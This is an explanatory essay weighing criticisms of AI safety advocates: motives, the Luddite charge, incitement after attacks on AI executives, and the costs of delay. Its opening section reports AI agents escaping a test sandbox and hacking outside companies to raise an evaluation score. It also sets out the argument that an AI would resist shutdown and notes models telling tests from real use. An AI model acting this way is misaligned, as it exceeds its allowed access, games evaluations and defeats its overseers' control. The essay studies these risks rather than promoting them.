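# Common criticisms of AI safety advocates and whether they hold up

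## Who AI safety advocates are, what they argue and who criticizes them

AI safety advocates are people who argue in public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and that companies and governments should do more to prevent one. They include researchers at companies that build AI, university scientists, staff of policy groups and campaigners who want AI development to stop. Their central worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

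That worry entered general politics in 2023, and criticism of the people who voice it soon followed. Critics have called them Luddites, cultists, salesmen for the AI industry and agents of its largest firms. Some of these charges conflict, since someone who opposes a technology is unlikely to be selling it, and they come from people who agree on little else.

### The core argument

Most versions of the case share a basic structure, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). It runs roughly as follows.

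1. AI may come to outperform humans at virtually all mental tasks, a level that researchers call superintelligence. It could happen fast if AI systems become good at AI research, because each system would then help to build a better successor. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965.
2. Developers have trouble specifying what an AI system should pursue, and trouble checking what it does pursue. The stock illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that this included his food. Alignment is the name for the missing skill: making a system pursue what its developers or users intend.
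3. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. They include staying in operation, gaining resources, becoming more capable and keeping the final goal unchanged. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. It requires no hatred of humans and no survival instinct, only the fact that a system cannot finish its task after someone has switched it off.
4. People will at some point notice that a system is not doing what they meant, and will try to correct it or shut it down. By then it has a reason to resist. If it also plans, persuades and finds software flaws better than they do, they may fail, and control could be gone for good.

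Advocates conclude that this could happen, but they differ on how likely it is. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Parts of this argument have been supported by observation. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed research published before December 2025. They found that AI models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes their behaviour harder to check, but judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control lastingly (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had left a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside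 companies. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that they did so to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The episode fits the claim that a system can pursue a goal by means its developers never wanted. It falls well short of the argument's last step, since one of the victims, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, detected and contained the intrusion by itself. Philosophers also dispute the reasoning that connects the steps. For instance, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the usual presentations of that problem support fears of catastrophe.

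People could also misuse AI to cause a catastrophe, which would require neither superintelligence nor a system with goals of its own, so someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still worry about it. A malicious group could use AI to design a pathogen or a chemical weapon. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues used drug-discovery software to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Designing a molecule is only part of making a weapon, and Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to assess how much material obstacles still hold attackers back. They also note that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the developers could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

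### How far advocates differ

People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about what to do. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day more than 1,200 had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many signers and told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that "they don't want a pause".

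Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He still works there and believes the company is trying its best. His colleague Jacob Coxon held a similar view of the danger and resigned over it. Many academics keep more distance from policy. Bengio warns of catastrophe in his own name, but the expert report he chairs makes no policy recommendations. Policy and watchdog groups press for rules on the companies, while campaigners such as PauseAI want to halt development of the most powerful systems. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers one reason for a halt. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and if he is right, the only way to avoid the danger is not to build a superintelligence.

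So a good objection to a ban on AI may not apply to an engineer who wants better monitoring. And a suspicion that is reasonable about a chief executive with shares in an AI company is much less reasonable about a retired professor.

### The critics

Investors and accelerationists are the richest group of critics. Accelerationists believe that people should develop AI as fast as possible and that slowing it does harm. Their best-known advocate in Washington is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcaster who served as President Trump's "AI czar" and still advises him. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, funds political groups that oppose AI regulation. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has described the risks as overblown.

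Researchers who study AI's present harms also criticize safety advocates, but unlike accelerationists, who want less restraint on AI companies, they generally want more. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, regards talk of extinction as a diversion spread by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants attention on problems that people can already document, such as misinformation, biased outputs and the loss of privacy.

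Other scientists doubt the forecasts. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative." Like Gebru, she also thinks it draws attention from more important matters. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, expects AI to advance gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, with each person's own AI assistant filtering out attacks by hostile AIs. He and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how the technology will behave.

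Optimists and pessimists about AI risk often seem to disagree more about causes and forecasts than about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk and compare the two groups. On existential risk, about 40% of the root disagreements concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, so the exact shares mean little, but their order suggests that evidence could in principle settle much of the disagreement.

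The Trump administration and its allies make up the last camp, which shares people and arguments with the accelerationists. Its criticism has the most practical effect because its members write or block the rules. The camp has also changed its position more than once.

### From the extinction statement to the "hoax" posts

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction circulated for years among researchers and in effective altruism before reaching a wide public in May 2023. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety work. Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely. On 30 May the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, which its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives in full. The signers declared that "[m]itigating the risk of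 extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks on a comparable scale. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signers. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement did not commit signers to a probability, a date or a policy, which helps to explain why people who compete and disagree with each other could all sign it.

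Trump returned to office in January 2025 and on his first day revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety testing. The next month Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. When Trump signed his AI plans into effect in July, Fortune (2025) described the ceremony as a victory lap for accelerationists. In November Sacks blamed public dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by a billion dollars, as Roytburg reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025).

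The administration became less confident in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had built a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) called Mythos, which was so good at finding ways to break into software that officials saw it as a threat to national security. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that the White House began to discuss government review of new models before release, an idea its own officials had mocked. Goldman (2026) likewise found the administration close to adopting many of the policies it had rejected. Officials were responding to the danger of hacking, though, and had not become convinced that AI might take over.

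On 8 September 2026, Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hubinger, a research lead at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Axios quoted Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, as saying that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

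Others had made Coxon's argument before. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's reach with that of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a near-identical warning and drew 6.1 million views, and of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 and drew about one million. Lichtenberg argues that the audience had changed. Opposition to data centers had become a majority view in the months before, and people already angry at the industry were ready to believe the worst of it. He also points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief gains credibility because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against the argument.

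Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with him. Trump answered two days later in posts quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He called the idea of "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax, likened it to warnings about climate change and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026).

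Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, as Hallas reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). He and his podcast co-hosts spoke of a "psyop", or psychological operation, which they linked to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI, according to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. Although he and Sacks were on the same side, Trump's attack assumed that regulation would ruin the big AI companies, while Sacks had long accused advocates of seeking regulation that would serve the industry's interests.

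Political and industry interests were also behind some of the backlash. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) sorted more than 10,000 posts into nine lines of attack, from "doomer cult" to the claim that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. He traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. Johnston is himself an advocate and founded the watchdog group the Midas Project. Because he searched for accounts that were pushing these attacks, his figures cannot show what share of all criticism comes from the industry. He also found critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left.

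### Four kinds of criticism

Critics of AI safety advocates can question their motives, the effects of their advocacy, the remedy they propose or the truth of their premises. Each kind of criticism has different implications if it is correct.

| Target | A typical charge | If it is correct | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motives | Advocates want money, sales or power | Listeners should put less trust in their word | Whether AI is dangerous |
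| Effects | The warnings speed up the race, or crowd out present harms | Advocates should change how they campaign | Whether AI is dangerous |
| Remedy | The rules would shut out small firms, or a pause would help China | Governments should look for a better remedy | Whether AI is dangerous |
| Premises | Superintelligence is far off, or easy to control | The danger is smaller than advocates believe | Dangers that rest on other premises, such as misuse |

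Critics often combine several of these criticisms. Sacks has accused advocates of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the regulated industry, or its largest firms, against the public interest. His accusation combines a claim about motive (advocates want capture) and a claim about remedy (their rules would produce it) with a claim that the fear is baseless, which evidence for the first two would not support.

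Whether a remedy is worthwhile depends partly on how likely catastrophe is. Delaying AI by a year has a far greater expected benefit if the chance of catastrophe is one in ten than if it is one in a million. A critic who objects only that the delay would do too much harm has therefore usually assumed something about the danger as well.

Attacks on motive can lead to the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by its source instead of by the reasons for it. A locksmith who warns that a lock is weak will earn money if the owner believes him, but the lock may still be weak, and the owner can find out by testing it. Both sides can commit this fallacy. If Johnston is right that industry money is behind much of the backlash, that doesn't make the arguments in those posts any weaker.

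Most people cannot check AI safety advocates' warnings themselves, because they have no access to unreleased models and no training to judge the research. They must rely on what researchers tell them, so it is fair to ask about the researchers' motives. A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that the researcher would be more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose a listener puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, and a well-informed researcher would be four times as likely to sound the alarm if the danger were real. The listener's odds should then rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. If the researcher would sound the alarm either way, because he is paid to or because all his friends do, the listener should stay at 10%. A bad motive can therefore cancel the value of a warning as evidence, but it gives no reason to go below 10%, and so no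 reason to call the danger a hoax.

This is why Coxon's finances made news. He left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, and told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which rules out that motive. He could still be sincere and wrong. The colleagues who backed him up may have formed their views in the same conversations he did, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The same questions apply to people who offer reassurance. Huang's company sells chips that AI developers would need fewer of if they slowed down, which is a reason to give his word less weight but doesn't show that he is wrong.

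## Whether AI safety advocates are against technology

Some critics call AI safety advocates Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early 19th century. The most reasonable form of this charge is that someone who objects to every new technology will object to AI whether or not it is dangerous, so listeners learn nothing from the warning. Readers can check whether advocates object to everything new, because advocates have published what they want to stop, and some have spent heavily on other technologies.

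### From the Luddite Award to "decels"

Critics accused AI safety advocates of opposing technology years before ChatGPT was released. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had warned that AI could doom humanity. They received 27% of a public vote among ten nominees (ITIF, 2016). The others included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", Wyoming for outlawing citizen science, and states that had banned red-light cameras. ITIF (2015) had called all ten nominations cases of "neo-Luddism in action".

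The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, then partly withdrew the accusation. He asked whether Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, the best-known winners, were Luddites personally, and answered "No, of course not." He complained instead that they encouraged people who were, and that their talk would scare governments and investors away from AI. Investors have since put enormous sums into it. Musk was also an odd choice for the award, because he had helped found OpenAI ten days before the nominations came out. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* recalls that the previous year's award had gone to states that stopped his car company, Tesla, from selling directly to customers.

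Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, argued in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" that every new technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic, a fear that spreads until people believe the technology will destroy society. He granted that many technologies had done harm and that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern. But he thought panic made serious concerns harder to deal with, and he believed AI had set off a full-blown one.

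Four months later Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, dropped most of these qualifications. He listed "existential risk" beside sustainability, tech ethics and risk management as names for a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life". He called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" and counted deceleration among his enemies. He wrote that the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but he also attributed resentment, bitterness and rage to the people who held those ideas. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), the list of enemies spoiled a potentially powerful argument, that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself. Andreessen could have made that argument without claiming that anything was wrong with the people who disagreed with him.

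Accelerationists have since shortened "decelerationist" to "decel" and use it as an insult. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", as clearer about what it opposes than what it wants, with AI safety and effective altruism among its chief adversaries. The insult is now used rather loosely. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied it to a president who had thrown out his predecessor's AI safety rules.

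The name-calling rests on an argument from history. People feared earlier technologies, and most of those fears turned out to be wrong or exaggerated, so the fear of AI probably is too. This is a decent rule of thumb. Many people do expect the worst of anything new, while using the previous decade's inventions without a thought.

How much the rule can prove about AI depends on which inventions are compared. Andreessen's list includes electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, but not nuclear or chemical weapons, which governments restrict without being called Luddites. Even if weapons are a separate category, people disagree about whether advanced AI will behave more like a radio or more like a weapon, and grouping it with the inventions on his list doesn't settle that disagreement.

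Defenders of the broad comparison reasonably reply that nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so the record of technology as a whole is the best available. They add that anyone who uses a narrower group instead, such as self-replicating pathogens, has only a few cases to go on and has probably picked them to get the answer they wanted. I think they are right about where to start, but reasons specific to AI could justify a different conclusion. Advocates offer such reasons, mainly that no radio or car could make plans or had any reason to resist being switched off. These reasons may be bad, but we can't tell that from the history of radio.

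Someone can also accept the rule and still want to stop. A person who thinks AI has a 90% chance of being the best technology ever invented and a 10% chance of killing everyone is, in one sense, an optimist about AI. They can want to stop because of the 10% without being against technology, just as an engineer can keep a bridge closed because she gives it a one-in-ten chance of collapse without being against bridges.

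### What the main appeals would stop

The first AI safety appeal to reach a wide public made a narrow request, not the broad demands one would expect if hostility to technology were behind it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" and was not meant to halt other AI research or withdraw products already on the market. It suggested setting the limit with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. By the end of March, more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed the letter, and such a group is unlikely to be hostile to technology.

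The letter's organizers modeled their proposed pause on one in biology. In the 1970s scientists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they worried about the hazards. A 1975 conference at Asilomar in California drew up rules under which the work could go on, and biotechnology then made huge progress. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the letter, because those biologists mostly worked in universities and could agree to wait, whereas AI companies were competing for customers, and the leading ones did not pause. Six months would also have been too short. The Future of Life Institute itself said that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer", so a critic could reasonably suspect that a temporary pause would turn into a long one.

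The next big appeal, a statement the same institute organized in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence with no fixed end date. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for doing so. The statement opens by saying that AI tools could bring great gains in health and prosperity, and it doesn't call for limits on chatbots or medical AI. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify where development would have to stop. Companies make general-purpose models a bit more capable each time rather than running a separate superintelligence project they could cancel, so an effective ban would have to stop them somewhere short of superintelligence.

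Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose strict limits on AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and critics are right to call their proposal hostile to AI research. They want an international treaty that puts advanced AI chips under monitoring. They suggest eight of the best chips of 2024 as a safe threshold, which many university laboratories and start-ups would exceed. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient ways to build AI, because they argue that better methods let people build a dangerous system with fewer chips, so a limit on chips alone would fail over time.

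Even so, a call for a halt is hard to read as hostility to technology. Yudkowsky has argued that humanity should use the time gained by a halt to make people more intelligent through biotechnology, a use of technology that many people would find alarming.

PauseAI falls somewhere in between. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and it aims to halt what it calls "dangerous frontier AI", according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). The pause is meant to let safety measures catch up, according to a CNN story carried by KRDO. A smaller group, Stop AI, wants to stop advanced AI development, not just pause it.

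The demands did become stricter between 2023 and 2025, going from a six-month halt to one with no fixed end. Critics can call this creeping prohibition, while advocates can answer that the models improved a great deal in the meantime and nobody acted on the milder request. Either way, the demands did not extend to other technologies, since all of these appeals are about AI and most are about its most powerful forms.

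### Advocates' record on other technologies

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, also funds technological progress in other fields, which suggests that it doesn't dislike new technology in general. The foundation, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, has paid for campaigns to make housing easier to build, and in 2025 it launched a $120 million fund to speed up economic growth and scientific progress. It has also supported work on gene drives, a technology that some environmental groups want a moratorium on. In 2017 it gave $17.5 million to Target Malaria, which works on gene drives designed to spread genetic changes through wild mosquito populations.

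Many advocates from effective altruism and the technology industry also think excessive caution about nuclear power and genetically modified crops did great damage. On nuclear power, their view is close to that of Andreessen, who blames the precautionary principle (the idea that a new technology should be proved harmless before anyone may use it) for "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime."

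Andreessen could use this agreement to make a better argument than the one he made: if advocates admit that fear stifled nuclear power, they need to explain why they trust the same instinct about AI. Their answer has to be that the worst cases differ. A reactor accident can ruin a region, but people elsewhere survive, learn from it and build safer reactors. A loss of control over a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn anything. Andreessen denies that this can happen because, in his view, AI is a machine that has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. So the dispute is almost entirely about how AI works, not about attitudes to technology.

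It would take a survey, not a few examples, to establish what advocates think of technologies such as nuclear reactors and gene editing. These examples also come mostly from one part of the movement. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on the welfare of wild animals. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, had earlier chained himself to a security fence to protest for abortion rights. Their backgrounds give little indication of their views on nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for arms control on autonomous weapons, a cause that is also on ITIF's list of nominees. The institute therefore wants to restrain both AI and autonomous weapons, although it is fairly common to oppose a weapon because it kills people.

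An article in The Conversation argues that Musk and Bill Gates don't reject technology or innovation, only the belief that every technological advance is good for society. If the evidence about funders and researchers is typical of safety advocates, their warnings deserve more weight, because they come from people who usually welcome new technology rather than from habitual objectors.

### Allies who oppose AI altogether

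Many other people do object to AI itself, or to the data centers it runs on, and here the charge is more plausible. Advocates have benefited from this opposition, though it comes mostly from concerns other than extinction. It probably widened the audience for Coxon's resignation. Advocates' own coalitions have also become broad. The signers of the 2025 superintelligence statement included Geoffrey Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Prince Harry. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a partnership with Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, to protect families from AI companion apps.

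Some advocates are uncomfortable with such allies. They want AI development to slow down, but they think complaints about its water and energy use are overstated, and they remember that similar campaigns also blocked housing and power stations. Others reply that successful political movements have always included people who agree on little beyond the next step. I find it hard to fault a joint demand that each side supports for its own reasons. But an advocate who repeated a complaint about water that he believed was false, to recruit people, would deserve criticism for dishonesty, not for Luddism.

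Some of these potential allies accept the name "Luddite". Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that the original Luddites were skilled craftsmen who understood machines well. They smashed industrial weaving machines because a few owners, backed by the state, were using them to take control of the workers' livelihoods. In this account, the equivalent today is refusing to let corporations alone decide how AI enters schools, newsrooms and workplaces.

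If that history is right, the comparison fits critics of AI's effect on work much better than it fits AI safety advocates. The Luddites wanted a say over machines that worked as their owners intended, whereas safety advocates fear AI that doesn't, and they expect it to harm its owners along with everyone else.

### Attacks on AI companies and the charge of incitement

The Luddites also broke machines, and since late 2025 a few people have threatened or attacked AI companies. The first serious alarm came on 21 November 2025, when OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place. Callers had told the police that Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". According to Goldman, he had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop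 AI said in a public statement, quoted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that members had found his home unlocked and empty and had alerted security staff at the major AI companies. They knew of no specific threat but feared that he might be a danger to himself or others. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail over a fence at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosecutors say Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw it, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and told guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. They also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer says he was suffering from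 acute psychosis. Two months after the attack, police were still looking for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

Moreno-Gama had clearly absorbed the case for AI risk. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that the criminal complaint quotes him on "our impending extinction". According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*, he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on a Discord server linked to PauseAI, after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and described AI development as "a race to the grave". The fuller version of CNN's story, on KTVZ, reported that he had also talked to the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the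 insurer UnitedHealthcare.

The main groups condemned the attack at once. In Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the suspect had joined the group's public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which moderators had flagged as ambiguous and answered with a warning. It says he had held no role in the group and attended none of its events. The group also disclosed that a moderator had begun deleting his messages after the attack, as it usually does when it bans a user, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would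 get him banned, and had stopped posting when told that it would.

Other incidents had unclear causes or causes other than fear of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a data center in his district. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone, and he left without violence or arrest. Another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened employees' children over what he claimed was a theft.

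Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, accepts that Elmore never advocates violence but still blames the rhetoric. She told Goldman that young, anxious people in search of a purpose can become radicalized when prominent figures such as Yudkowsky keep telling them that extinction is imminent, even if nobody asks them to hurt anyone. Andreessen made a similar prediction in 2023, when he called AI risk a cult and warned that cults can end in violence.

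The suspect's writings make it plausible that these ideas shaped his choice of target, but they do not establish that he would have been peaceful without them. A person in a psychotic state may fixate on any frightening idea they encounter, and no trial has yet tested either side's account of his mental state. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, warns against grouping those who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force. In his reading, the Luddites turned violent after nobody listened to them, so excluding peaceful groups from the debate could make attacks more likely.

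PauseAI makes the same argument for itself, saying that without organized, peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. The evidence only partly supports this. Both forums discouraged Moreno-Gama from talking about violence, but he allegedly went ahead anyway. Kirchner's case is harder for advocates because he was a founder of Stop AI, not a stranger on a public server. Elmore had expelled him and Reichstadter from PauseAI before they started Stop AI, because they wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience, but her strictness only kept the trouble out of her own organization.

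Any sincere warning of mass death could push an unstable listener toward violence, whether the subject is AI, climate change or abortion. If the danger is real, silence would put far more people at risk than the warning does, so the charge of incitement is a reason to stop warning only if one already thinks the advocates are wrong. The charge is a fair objection to careless wording, because advocates can describe a danger without claiming a certainty they lack or portraying particular executives as murderers. The same standard applies to their opponents, including an investor who tells his readers that slowing AI down is a form of murder.

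## What slowing or restricting AI would cost

Andreessen's talk of murder distracts from a serious objection. Someone can believe that advanced AI might kill everyone and still oppose slowing it down, because delay would also cause deaths, a rival country might not wait, and enforcing the limits might require a police state. How much these objections matter depends on the policy, because an indefinite worldwide halt would have far greater downsides than a rule requiring companies to test their models before release.

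### Lives lost to delay

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, fears that AI will repeat the history of nuclear power. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that oil companies worked for years to make people afraid of nuclear energy. That fear held back new plants, and air pollution from other energy sources led to millions of premature deaths. Ng thinks exaggerated worries about AI could similarly harm the many people who would benefit from faster progress.

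He gives no source for the death toll, and any estimate depends on how many reactors utilities would have built without the fear, since many projects also ran far over budget. But he is right that the fear led to deaths, because coal plants kill people in normal operation, while reactors kill them only in rare accidents. Deaths caused by caution are easy to miss because nobody can identify the particular people who would have lived. Still, the example can't establish that caution about AI is excessive, because people can call the fear of reactors exaggerated only after some 70 years of running them, and superintelligence has no such record.

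Delaying superintelligence could mean that people die whom it would have saved. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean that 0.75% of the people now alive die, while extinction would kill everyone. The delay would therefore be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%. This threshold changes a lot under other assumptions.

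| Assumption | Loss from a year's delay | Loss from extinction | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prevents every death | 60 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents one death in ten | 6 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.075 points |
| AI gives ten more years to each person who would have died | 600 million years of life | 320 billion years of life (40 each) | about 0.19 points |
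| AI prevents every death, and 800 billion future people count too | 60 million lives | 808 billion lives | about 0.007 points |

Counting years of life lowers the bar because most people who die in a given year are old, and extinction would take far more years from a child than a delay takes from an 85-year-old. If AI could make old people young again, everyone would have the same long life to lose, and the bar would go back up to 0.75 points.

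Counting future generations makes the biggest difference. A year's delay would hardly affect them, but extinction would prevent them from ever living. Some people don't think a person who never exists has lost anything, and for them the last row doesn't apply.

The safety gained from a year of delay is harder to estimate. If the risk is 10%, the low end of Hinton's range, and a year of research removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point. That is enough to justify the delay even if AI would end death altogether. If the risk is 1%, the same research removes only 0.1 points, which is too little unless AI would prevent far fewer deaths or we also count future generations. A year of delay with no extra safety work would not reduce the risk.

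The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make extinction a serious academic subject, gives a much more detailed calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, pointing out that about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its arrival, which is how long they would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%.

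The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, while many advocates want to wait until launching is safer. Bostrom therefore works out how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk every year. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months when the risk starts at 20% and more than nine years when it starts at 50%. An early launch is favored if research is very slow, because waiting gains little, or very fast, because the work is soon finished.

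Some of these waits are too short because Bostrom overstates the yearly death rate. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%. The true figure is about 0.75%, because most people alive today will die decades from now. In his simplest model, the wait should end once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *r* is the rate at which research shrinks the risk. With a death rate of 2.5% and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, the wait should end at a risk of about 19%, which a starting risk of 20% reaches in eight months. With the true death rate, which will rise a little as today's population ages, the wait should end at 6% or 7%, which takes about ten years to reach.

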